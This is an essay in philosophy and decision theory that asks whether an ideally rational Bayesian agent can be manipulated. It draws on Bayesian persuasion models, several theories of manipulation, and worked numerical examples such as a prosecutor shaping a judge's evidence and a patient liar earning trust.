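# Whether an ideally rational agent can be manipulated

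## What does it mean to ask whether an ideally rational agent can be manipulated?

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers typically distinguish from coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure and exaggerating the advantages of one option. Many of these seem to require a defect in the target, such as excessive guilt or gullibility, but philosophers disagree about whether all manipulation does. One way to find out is to ask whether anyone could manipulate a target who has no such defect.

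In the economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a judge who never makes a mistake in reasoning. She must convict or acquit a defendant, and she cares only about reaching the just verdict. Her evidence comes from a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation, so he cannot lie about a result or hide it. But he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. He can gain from these choices even though the judge knows he made them to get a conviction. In this example, when he designs the investigation as well as he can, she convicts twice as often as she would if the investigation always revealed the truth.

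Economists call the prosecutor the sender and the judge the receiver. They have proved that a sender can steer a perfect reasoner, meaning that he can change what she does, in the direction he wants, by choosing what she sees. This doesn't settle whether he has manipulated her, because a teacher who picks the clearest experiment for a class also controls what the pupils see, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

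### The vulnerability claim

The vulnerability claim is that influence is manipulative only if it works through a flaw or weakness of the target. If that is true, the prosecutor did not manipulate the judge, however much he steered her.

Something like this claim underlies much of the writing on the subject. Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), holds that understanding manipulation requires some knowledge of human psychology, including "how we depart from perfect rationality". He does not explicitly assert the vulnerability claim, and he doubts that any single definition covers every case of manipulation, so he is an example of the outlook rather than a defender of the exact thesis. One of his opening cases shows why the outlook is attractive and also where it might fail. A hotel near a beach advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out resort, cleaning and beach fees that together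 add $90. If a guest has stayed at such hotels before and books because the fees slipped her mind, the advertisement worked through a lapse on her part. But a guest from a country where hotels never add fees may have had every reason to take $200 as the price. It is hard to find a lapse in her case, because she reasoned well from incomplete information.

Anne Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* comes closer to stating the claim outright. In the more intuitive of her two formulations, manipulating a person means intentionally making her succumb to a weakness. A weakness is a trait or disposition that makes her likely to fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in a way that typically does not serve her interests. Barnhill adds "contextual" weaknesses, which are dispositions that usually serve a person well but harm her in the present setting.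 Her example is the habit of quickly fitting information into a framework, which a speaker can exploit by overwhelming an audience with acronyms and then showing one alarming chart.

The addition makes the vulnerability claim trivially true if any disposition that a sender can turn to his advantage counts as a weakness. The judge's habit of responding correctly to evidence would then be a contextual weakness whenever she faced a clever prosecutor. For the claim to be informative, only a departure from ideal rationality in the target, such as a bias, weakness of will or a faulty inference, can count as a flaw.

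In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects a closely related claim, that manipulation must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. Gorin describes this as the dominant view, but argues that a manipulator can rely entirely on good reasons and sound arguments.

### The ideally rational agent

Here, an ideally rational agent has coherent beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

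Coherence is a requirement on credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A judge who is 20 per cent confident of guilt has a credence of 0.2 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the requirement for a list of possibilities of which exactly one must hold. The credences in them must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A standard argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to more than 1. She will then pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. She has spent $105 and will collect $100 whatever happens. Philosophers argue about how much this proves, since a confident person might refuse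 both bets because she hates gambling. Still, it is a pure example of exploitation through a flaw. The seller needs to know only that the buyer's credences are incoherent, not whether the proposition is true.

Bayes' rule governs what happens when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The credence before the evidence, P(H), is the prior; the credence after it, P(H | E), is the posterior. Suppose the judge's prior for guilt is 0.2, and a laboratory compares fibres from the scene with the defendant's coat. She thinks a match has a probability of 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent. That gives her four possibilities:

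| | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Innocent | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The laboratory reports a match. She sets the "no match" column to zero and divides the two remaining numbers by their sum, 0.26, so that they add up to 1. Her credence in guilt becomes 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Had the laboratory reported no match, it would have fallen to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

Before the test, the judge expects a match with probability 0.26, and if she weights each of the two posteriors by its probability, she gets back her prior of 0.2. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, states the general result that a rational receiver's posterior, averaged over everything the sender might report, equals her prior. If she expected to be more confident after hearing him, she should already be more confident now. So no sender can systematically push her beliefs in one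 direction, a protection that a biased agent may well lack.

It does not extend to what she does, because her actions depend on expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow give their judge a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so convicting has an expected utility equal to her credence in guilt, and acquitting has 1 minus that credence. She acquits at a credence of 0.2 and convicts at 0.69, since 0.69 is greater than 0.31. She also acquits at 0.03, as she would have done without the test. The bad result therefore left the prosecutor no worse off, while the good result won him the case, even though her average credence did not change.

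The judge need not calculate expected utility in her head, because rational agents only have to choose as if they maximised it, as the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* points out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is rationality in pursuing whatever ends one has. It also reports four major challenges to the theory, from infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

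### What the definition leaves open

This definition doesn't require the agent to be well informed. Among a thousand defendants who fit the judge's numbers, the test will produce about 260 matches, about 80 of them for innocent people. The judge will convict everyone who matches without making any error of reasoning.

The definition also places few constraints on the agent's prior. After seeing a hundred black ravens, a coherent agent may become more or less confident that the next one will be black, depending on her prior. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want priors to be free from bias, though they and their critics disagree about what that requires. The choice of prior becomes especially important when it concerns the sender. An agent might begin almost certain that prosecutors pick forensic tests at random. If nothing in her experience has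 counted against this, she can update flawlessly and still badly misjudge the prosecutor she faces. Ideal rationality in the bare sense is therefore compatible with ignorance of the sender's aims and method.

She may also face a deadline. If she has to rule on Friday and the laboratory will report on Monday, even perfect reasoning cannot give her the results in time, so she makes the best ruling she can on the evidence she has by Friday.

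Formal models often grant the agent a good deal more than this, and the extra assumptions are easy to overlook:

- The receiver knows the sender's strategy. Little counts this as part of being "fully rational", and Kamenica (2019), reviewing the field, likewise keeps to decision makers who understand how the information they receive comes about. A great deal hangs on it. If a prosecutor could say anything he liked at no cost, and the judge knew that he would say "guilty" regardless, the word would carry no information for her. A judge equally good at probability who took him for a neutral expert would change her mind.

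- Sender and receiver share a prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume this, whereas Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, allow rational people to start from different ones.

- The agent is logically omniscient, with a credence of 1 in every logical truth. This one is less of an extra than it looks, because it follows from coherence in its standard form. A weaker version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses in its entry on Bayesian epistemology, lets the agent have no opinion at all on some propositions, theorems included.

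- The agent has a perfect memory. Updating by Bayes' rule never lowers a credence of 1, so whatever she once learned for certain she goes on believing for certain. The rule makes no provision for forgetting.

- Computation is free and instant. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory. He had gathered no new evidence. An agent who had computed every consequence in advance would have had nothing left to discover by calculation.

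Memory, logic and computation concern how well the agent reasons. Knowing the sender's strategy is a matter of information, and an agent can lack that information, or have a different prior from the sender's, without any flaw in her reasoning. A case therefore proves less if the sender can steer the receiver only because she doesn't know his aims or method, since he may simply be exploiting her ignorance. His influence is much harder to attribute to ignorance when she knows both, as in the prosecutor example.

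### Trying, succeeding and reprogramming

Some definitions of manipulation define only the attempt. In a 1978 analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on manipulation, Joel Rudinow defines attempting to manipulate someone as trying to influence her by deception or by playing on a "supposed weakness". The weakness is only "supposed" because the target may not have it. Robert Noggle's account is also about attempts, and Barnhill amends it because she treats manipulation as a success term, meaning that a person who tries and fails has not manipulated anyone.

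Trying to manipulate an ideally rational agent is easy. A prosecutor who flatters a judge has tried, even if the flattery has no effect on her. Whether he can succeed is a harder question. To succeed, he must change what she believes or does in the way he intended, and he must do it by means that make the influence manipulation. Economic models bear on the first condition. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their receiver as understanding that the sender means to manipulate her action, but their theorems don't establish whether his influence counts as manipulation.

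Some ways of changing an agent would work on anybody, so they don't test the vulnerability claim. In the literature on free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming a whole mind. In one such case, which Gorin takes from Alfred Mele, a dean wants a colleague to be more industrious and hires psychologists to brainwash her, replacing her old values with new ones. Such a team could presumably remake the judge too, but it would do so by overriding her reasoning or putting a different agent in her place, and neither shows that her reasoning could be exploited. Threats should be set aside for a different reason: someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint may be choosing perfectly well among the options the thief has left. The informative cases are those in which the target keeps her values and capacities, nobody threatens her, and the influence still works.

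### What the answer would settle

One clear case of a flawless agent being manipulated would show that manipulation does not require a flaw in the target. A defender of the vulnerability claim could reply that the agent's reasoning contained a hidden lapse, or that she reasoned perfectly but was not manipulated. The second reply needs independent support. If its only ground is that the sender exploited no flaw, it assumes the vulnerability claim is true.

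One of Barnhill's own examples counts somewhat against the claim. A parent who wants a family camping trip asks the children who wants to go while a reluctant partner is listening. The children cheer, and the partner agrees rather than disappoint them. An ideally rational partner who cared about the children might well agree too, because once they have cheered, agreeing may be the best option left. Barnhill calls this manipulation of a situation rather than of a person, sets it aside, and admits that she has no unified account of both. Her definition in terms of weakness still stands for the cases it covers, but the example makes it harder to defend the view that weakness is essential to manipulation in general.

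A negative answer would prove less than a positive one. If nobody could manipulate an ideally rational agent, every victim of manipulation would have some flaw, but it would not strictly follow that the manipulation worked through that flaw. A negative answer would still be good evidence that it did, since an influence that doesn't depend on a person's flaws should also work without them.

The answer affects how people can protect themselves from manipulation. If manipulation always requires a flaw in the target's reasoning, a person who trains herself out of her biases becomes steadily harder to manipulate, and would be immune if she removed every flaw. If it doesn't, better reasoning protects her against only some manipulators. Against the rest, she needs other sources of evidence, a say in which tests are run, or more time before she has to decide.

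## Which theories of manipulation require a flaw in the target?

Philosophers who define manipulation seldom ask what their definition implies about an ideally rational target, but a reader can usually work it out by checking whether each condition in the definition could hold for such a target. If any condition could not, the definition requires a flaw. Fewer theories require one than their wording suggests, and for several the answer depends on how one reads a single word, such as "reason" or "mistake".

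### Bypassing or subverting reason

According to the view that Gorin regards as dominant, a manipulator must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. He means the capacities to revise beliefs in line with logic, weigh options by one's own beliefs and values, adjust to new information, and act on the resulting judgement. All of these work perfectly in an ideally rational agent, so she seems immune to manipulation, but whether she is depends on what bypassing and subverting involve.

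The purest examples of bypassing are hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message produces behaviour with no input from deliberation. An ideal agent always does what her credences and utilities recommend, so a message that changed neither could not change what she does, and nobody could manipulate her this way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if manipulation had to bypass deliberation this completely, guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure would not count as manipulation.

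A looser version requires only that the influence bypass conscious reasoning. This doesn't require a flaw in the target, because an ideal agent only has to choose as if she maximised expected utility, consciously or not. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), a research agenda for designers, gives the example of a person who judges things by whether she recognises them. This is rational if recognition correlates with the quality she is trying to judge, and someone who triggers the habit need not be manipulating her. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) gives more everyday examples, such as smiling at a clerk or dressing well for a job interview. On the looser version, ideal agents can be manipulated, but only if a good deal of ordinary courtesy also counts as manipulation.

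A manipulator can subvert the target's capacities by exciting a state of mind that stops them from working. In one of Gorin's examples, a man who has grudgingly agreed to see a play triggers his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play. In another, officials frighten the public before proposing a security bill. Neither trick would work on an ideal agent, because she has no compulsion that competes with her judgement, and fear would not make her give safety more weight than it already has in her utilities.

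Other manipulators exploit a defect the target already has. Gorin imagines a doctor who thinks a costly treatment would be wasted on a ninety-year-old patient. He tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of those who receive it do not survive, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she turns it down. Both sentences describe the same possibilities, so a coherent agent would give them the same credence and assign the treatment the same expected utility either way. The wording could sway such an agent only if she took it as evidence of what the doctor thinks, which might be a good inference.

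To cover both kinds of case, Gorin considers defining subversion by the purpose of the rational capacities. On a narrow definition, their purpose is to serve the agent's own ends, given her beliefs and values, and a manipulator prevents them from doing so. Nobody can do that to an agent who remains ideally rational. On a wide definition, their purpose is to guide her towards what she in fact has most reason to do, whether or not she knows the reasons, so ignorance alone can make them fail. If the judge convicts an innocent man because his coat matched the fibres, she reasons perfectly but does something she has decisive reason not to do. The widest version of the dominant view therefore doesn't require a flaw in the target.

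Claudia Mills's account, which Gorin treats as a step towards the wide definition, also requires a flaw in the target for some kinds of manipulation but not others. For Mills, a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound ones. An ideal agent would spot an invalid argument, but she may be unable to tell that a premise is false.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. This definition does not require a flaw in the target, since even an ideal agent needs evidence of an influence before she can take account of it. If a prosecutor secretly chose the one laboratory that tends to report matches, he would be influencing the judge covertly, however well she reasoned. If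 she knew his methods, he would not be manipulating her. On this theory, whether she can be manipulated depends on what she knows, and reasoning well protects her only by helping her find things out.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that the definition is false because some manipulation is open. A father tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip. An employee drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic who is up for the same promotion, offers her drinks, and openly wants her to relapse. In both cases the target plausibly has a weakness, excessive guilt or an addiction. Klenk also borrows an example from Krstić and Saville that depends much less on a weakness. During the Second World War, Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. They knew those soldiers would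 not believe the promise, but they were counting on white soldiers not to know this, or at least to suspect that some of their white comrades were racists who would expect defections. Mutual trust broke down, and the army withdrew the African American units. Once the distrust was real, withdrawing them may well have been sensible.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride manipulates her only if she fails to notice. Klenk thinks that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does. This is persuasive about manipulative acts but less so about successful manipulation, because success generally depends on the target's response. A liar, for example, hasn't deceived someone who didn't believe the lie. Defenders of the theory could say instead that manipulation is attempted hidden influence, which anyone can attempt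 on an ideal agent, but Klenk notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject this option.

### Two meanings of "mistake"

Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks govern them. Barnhill's 2014 definition also appeals to ideals, but requires the attempt to succeed.

An ideally rational agent could still have some of the faults Noggle describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts an emotion as faulty if it does not suit the situation, and a pattern of attention as faulty if it dwells on what matters less. An ideal agent may have unsuitable emotions, but they will not lead her to a choice that her credences and utilities do not support. Noggle also counts a belief as faulty if it is false, and an agent who reasons well can still have false beliefs.

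The difficulty is plainer in his more recent theory, the Mistake Account of 2025, which holds that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. A belief can be a mistake because it is false or because the believer's evidence does not support it, and the fibre test from the judge's case shows the difference. Suppose the defendant is innocent and his coat happens to match. The judge's credence in his guilt rises from 0.2 to 0.69, and her error, measured as the squared distance between her credence and the truth, grows from 0.04 to 0.48. Yet 0.69 is exactly the credence that her evidence supports, and the larger error is bad luck. She was right to welcome the test, because it cuts her average error over all the possible results from 0.16 to about 0.075.

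An ideally rational agent can have a false belief (strictly, a high credence in something false) but not an unjustified one. She can therefore be manipulated on Noggle's theory if a false belief is enough to count as a mistake, but not if the belief must be unjustified by her own evidence. Writers who favour this kind of theory also disagree about whether the influence must aim at a real mistake or only at what the influencer believes is one. On the second reading, someone who wrongly thinks a medicine is useless and persuades a patient to trust it is trying to manipulate her into a belief that is in fact true.

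Inducing a mistake is also different from exploiting a flaw. Gorin describes a doctor who uses the framing effect to get a severely depressed patient to make the decision that her considered judgement supports but her depression makes difficult. The doctor exploits a bias, but the patient makes no mistake. The unlucky judge makes a mistake without having a flaw exploited, so a philosopher could accept the Mistake Account and still reject the vulnerability claim.

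Cohen doubts that manipulators need to induce a mistake in any sense. In one of his cases, Gabby is indifferent between two options, A and D, and Daphne wants her to choose D. Daphne argues her into B, lets her get used to it, then argues her into C and then D. Cohen thinks Gabby's reasoning is sound throughout. If her credences and utilities stay fixed, she must find each option at least as good as the one before it. Since she is indifferent between A and D, all four must be equally good to her. Daphne has led her through a series of ties, where any choice is rational. An ideal agent could be led the same way, although she would lose nothing by it.

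Rudinow defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. A manipulator can deceive an ideally rational agent if he can give her misleading evidence that she has no reason to distrust, but she has no flaw for him to play on. Rudinow at first listed pressure separately, but he removed it because he came to think that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

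### Pressure

Theories that count non-coercive pressure as manipulation do not require a flaw in the target. Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986), whose early account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because doing so seems likely to keep relations with the doctor good. An ideally rational patient might do the same, since a good relationship with one's doctor has value. Most proponents of pressure theories claim only that such pressure is one form of manipulation.

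Noggle disagrees. His Mistake Account has to explain how manipulative pressure involves a mistake, and he says the mistake is akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. If an incentive is large enough to make compliance the target's best option, she is right to comply. On Cohen's reading, Noggle thinks manipulative pressure succeeds only when the target "mistakenly chooses the lesser good". An ideal agent never does that, so on this account nobody could manipulate her by pressure.

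The encyclopedia's stock example of emotional blackmail can be used to test this. Tonya wants to do Y, Irving wants her to do X, and he lets her know that he will sulk if she does Y. Suppose Y is worth 10 to her and X is worth 7. Let *s* be the amount by which a sulk would reduce Y's value to her, and *p* her credence that he would carry out the threat. Y is now worth 10 − *ps*, and an ideal Tonya switches to X exactly when *ps* is greater than 3. If *s* is 2, she ignores the threat, though a weaker-willed Tonya who can't face a scene might give in. Noggle's theory fits that weaker-willed Tonya well. If *s* is 5 and she is sure he will sulk, Irving's threat has reduced Y's value to 5, so she responds correctly by doing X, without any weakness of will.

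On Noggle's account, Irving manipulates her in the first version but not in the second. This is odd, because he has only made his sulking worse, and that does not seem like a way to stop being manipulative.

One could reply that Irving has manipulated Tonya's situation and not Tonya herself. Mills would reserve the word "manipulation" for certain changes inside the target, and the threat changes Tonya's options. But Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, also applies the term to situations, including cases where the change makes it rational for the target to choose as the manipulator wishes. His example is Rudinow's malingerer, who games a hospital's admission rules. It also isn't obvious that a sulk manipulates only the situation. The encyclopedia compares it with Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous. Emotional blackmail seems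 to interfere with someone's mind at least as directly as planting the handkerchief does.

A sulk is still a mild threat, and we learn little from threats about whether anyone can exploit an agent's reasoning. Cohen's better examples contain no threat. He uses the family camping trip as a counterexample to Noggle: the partner who agrees rather than disappoint the cheering children is being "rational, even wise", but has still been cornered. He also describes a shrewd beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and only then approaches the father. The father often gives to charity but would not have stopped in the street. In the shop, his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates look extravagant beside the beggar's need. He gives, which is right by his own values, and an ideal agent with the same values would give too.

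Noggle has a reason to keep weakness of will in his theory despite these cases. Without it, he would have to explain what trickery and pressure have in common, or accept that "manipulation" names two unrelated things. Having to do either would be a real problem for his theory, but it isn't evidence that the father or the camping partner made a mistake.

### The influencer's attitude to reasons

Another group of theories looks mainly at the influencer. Gorin's own definition, which he developed outside the 2014 paper and which Cohen quotes in full, applies when one person deliberately and without coercion gets another to do something, and at least one of these holds:

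- the influencer believes the target lacks sufficient reason to do it;
- he believes she has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates him;
- he is motivated by her sufficient reason, but leads her to act on some other reason;
- he uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as framing or background music.

Only the last item requires a flaw in the target. An influencer can meet either of the middle two while telling an ideal agent only relevant truths. The definition also distinguishes the teacher from the prosecutor, who looked alike earlier. The teacher picks the clearest experiment because it gives her pupils good reason to believe the result. The prosecutor may think the judge has good reason to convict, but he would want the conviction even if the judge had none.

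Gorin's definition is too broad. Cohen imagines that Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully says that she would meet useful contacts there. His motive is that Dina might bring her friend, whom he wants to see. Because his motive is not Dina's reason for going, he meets Gorin's definition, yet Cohen thinks he has simply answered her question well. In a second version, David seeks Dina out to invite her, knowing that she is attracted to him and will read more into the invitation. Cohen calls that manipulation. Both verdicts seem right, but they can't both be right under Gorin's definition. If an ulterior motive were enough for manipulation, it would be easy to manipulate anyone who takes advice, including an ideally rational agent.

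Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to her the reasons she may have to do so. He need not wish her ill. A parent who gets a child to bed by whatever works is manipulating the child on this account, though Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. The definition doesn't depend on how well the target reasons.

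Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* briefly discusses an ideally rational target, Mr Spock, the supremely logical character from *Star Trek*. Suppose that written proofs are the only way to influence Spock, and that they always reveal reasons to him. Klenk's first condition for non-manipulative influence is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Since the proofs can never fail to reveal reasons to Spock, every influencer meets this condition and nobody could manipulate him. Klenk thinks this is wrong, because people can use good reasoning for nefarious ends, and adds a second condition, that the method would reveal reasons if chosen. But proofs meet that condition too, so adding it does not appear to help. Klenk's simpler formula from 2021 does better, because an influencer can fail to care whether his proofs reveal reasons to Spock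 even though they always do.

Klenk's 2021 account defines manipulative action but, as he acknowledges, leaves open what it is for someone to have been manipulated. It implies that people can act manipulatively towards an ideal agent, which was never much in doubt, but it does not settle whether they can succeed in manipulating one.

Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator uses the target's agency rather than bypassing it, so that it is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". He intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Whether this can happen to an ideally rational agent depends on what kind of reasons Renzo has in mind, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about all theories of this type. If reasons are facts, an ideal agent can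 fail to respond to a fact that somebody has kept from her. If they are whatever her evidence supports, she always responds to them adequately and so cannot be manipulated in Renzo's sense.

### A concept without a definition

Cohen concludes from these difficulties that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation. He treats it as a cluster concept, ranging from clear cases to ones that are hardly different from ordinary influence. The features that make a case clearer include getting into the target's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, acting without transparency, having effects she does not want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Exploiting a vulnerability is not necessary, and an influence on an ideal agent would lack that feature but might have most of the others. The openly selective prosecutor would be a borderline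 case at best, since the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing and expects it.

| Theory | What the influencer does | Does it require a flaw in the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Produces behaviour without deliberation | Yes |
| Subverting reason, narrow definition | Stops her capacities from serving her own ends | Yes |
| Subverting reason, wide definition | Leads her away from what she in fact has reason to do | No |
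| Hidden influence: Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Influences her in a way she could not easily notice | No |
| Falling short of ideals: Noggle 1996, Barnhill 2014 | Gives her, or tries to give her, a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Not if a false belief is faulty enough |
| Induced mistake: Noggle 2025 | Makes her err | For pressure, yes; for belief, it depends on "mistake" |
| Deception or weakness: Rudinow | Deceives her, or plays on a supposed weakness | Not for deception |
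| Pressure: Faden, Beauchamp and King | Makes refusal costly, short of coercion | No |
| Failure to track reasons: Gorin | Influences her without being guided by her reasons | No |
| Carelessness: Klenk | Disregards whether his method reveals her reasons | No |
| Agency turned against itself: Renzo | Uses her agency to make her respond badly to her reasons | It depends on "reasons" |
| Cluster concept: Cohen | Shows enough of the typical features | No |

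### Gorin's cases against the dominant view

The table does not settle whether the vulnerability claim is true, because a definition can be wrong. Four cases in Gorin's 2014 paper challenge the claim more directly, because in each the target seems to reason well. An obvious reply is that the manipulation lies in a concealed motive or a false belief, not in the good reasons the influencer offers.

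In Gorin's Election case, a candidate named Jones quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives, although he is very sceptical about God. Gorin uses the case to reply to the idea that manipulators bypass reason altogether, since Jones's tactic works only because the voters infer from what he says that he is like them. The reply is plainly correct about this case, and Gorin grants that better-informed voters would probably have acted differently, but neither point supports the vulnerability claim. If most candidates who quote Scripture are believers, a voter who hears Jones do so is right to become more confident that he is one, so her reasoning is faultless even though her belief is false.

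The Lucrative Suicide case is meant as a counterexample to the narrow definition of subversion. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them for a time and then kills himself. Given Jacques's beliefs and values, his rational capacities worked exactly as the narrow definition requires.

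Jacques may have been wrong to think that a life without God is not worth living, and Gorin allows that James exploited this error. Cohen accepts the case as a counterexample to the idea that manipulators must subvert reason, and finds the manipulation in James's ulterior motive. Neither diagnosis identifies a flaw in Jacques's rationality, since coherence places few limits on what an agent values and the ulterior motive belongs to James. If James had admitted at the outset that he stood to inherit, his arguments would have been no weaker, but it is less clear that we would still call his conduct manipulation.

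Moving this case to an ideal agent raises a different problem. If she has a credence of 1 in every logical truth, her beliefs already reflect everything that follows from the premises she knows, so James can't change her mind by arguing from them. He would have to show her new evidence, such as a historical discovery that undermines a text she relies on. The case still works, but James now influences her by selecting evidence instead of by giving sound arguments.

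The Trust Me case does not need such a repair. A man plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. So that she will believe it, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true statements that she can easily check. Then he unexpectedly has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin uses the case to argue against the wide definition, because the man helped her to believe truths and to do what she had good reason to do.

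A patient liar, who says only true things until he can benefit from lying, can gain a Bayesian's trust even if she has allowed for that possibility. Suppose she begins with a credence of 0.6 that he is honest, 0.3 that he is a careless liar who tells the truth four times out of five, and 0.1 that he is a patient liar. She checks twenty of his claims and all are true. A careless liar would have about a 0.012 probability of telling the truth all twenty times. By Bayes' rule, her credence that he is honest rises to 0.85. Her credence that he is a patient liar also rises, to 0.14, because a patient liar is as likely as an honest person to have this record.

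Gorin denies that she was missing a reason to distrust him, since he never told the lie. This seems a little hasty, because for two months he did intend to lie, and she was wrong about that intention. But like the unlucky judge, she had a credence that her evidence supported. One might also object that he only prepared to manipulate her and never did. Gorin replies that if she read his journal a year later, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her all along and that her trust in him was the result.

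The Global Warming case is the weakest of the four. Candidate Green is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she made this central to her campaign, so she adopts whatever other positions poll well, argues for them persuasively, and wins. She then pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so people who voted for her because of them had objectively good reasons. Gorin intends this case, too, to defeat the wide definition.

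Gorin does not make clear how much the voters knew about the candidate's plans for emissions. If they knew and voted for her anyway, they accepted a package, as voters usually must, and it is hard to see how she manipulated them. If they did not know, they were missing a fact that bore directly on their choice, and the merits of her other policies do not make up for that. The example is stronger if her emissions policies were also right. Then the voters had excellent reason to elect her, but she got them to do it for different reasons, which is manipulation under both Gorin's definition and Renzo's. An ideal voter would be no better protected, because she can't weigh a plan that nobody has told her about.

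Klenk considers the mirror image of Green, a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. A theorist who wants to place the fault in the voters might say they broke a rule against acting on insincere influence. Klenk observes that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated. The broken rule is better understood as one that applies to the politician. If so, anyone who makes the concealed-motive reply gives up the vulnerability claim, because they explain the manipulation by a fault in the influencer.

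The defender can still say that Jones and the false adviser deceive people without manipulating them. Cohen provides some independent support for separating the two. A passer-by asks a grumpy man on a street corner whether the road leads to the market, and the man says he has no idea, because he wants to avoid a conversation. He lies, but he takes no interest in how the passer-by thinks and has no use for him in any plan, so he does not seem to be manipulating him. The adviser in Trust Me, by contrast, spends two months working out what his victim will find convincing and arranging his behaviour around it, to prepare her for a part in his plan.

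## Can lies or selected truths mislead a perfect Bayesian?

If an ideally rational agent knows that a prosecutor would say "guilty" whether or not it was true, she gives the word no weight. According to a proof by Little, the same holds for any sender who always wants the receiver to do more of something and can say anything without penalty, as long as she knows this about him. Such a sender would choose whichever message worked best, true or not. A lie can mislead her only if she has reason to think speakers say such things more often when they are true.

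A perfect Bayesian often has good reason to believe what she is told, even when some speakers lie. Suppose 30 per cent of used cars have been in a crash. When buyers ask about this, 80 per cent of sellers answer truthfully and the rest always say no. Out of 1,000 sellers, 700 say no truthfully and 60 say no falsely. A buyer who knows these figures and hears "no" should raise her credence that the car has never crashed from 0.7 to 700/760, or about 0.92, because about 92 per cent of such answers are true. But 60 buyers in every thousand become more confident of something false without making any error in reasoning.

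If only 20 per cent of sellers were honest, a "no" would raise her credence to less than 0.75. So a lie is more persuasive when most other people tell the truth and the listener correctly believes that they do.

### What counts as deception

Whether those 60 sellers deceived their buyers depends on what deception is. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates it from lying. A lie is a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, however the audience takes it. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly, a message *m* is deceptive if there is another possible message *n* such that

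credences after *m* = *p* × (credences after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × ρ,

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is some set of credences that gives the truth no chance at all. The receiver must also give the truth some credence after *n*. In the car example, a buyer who hears "no" has a credence of about 0.08 that the car has crashed. Had the seller said "yes", it would have been 1. Her actual credences are therefore a mixture of 8 per cent truth and 92 per cent error, and the false "no" is deceptive.

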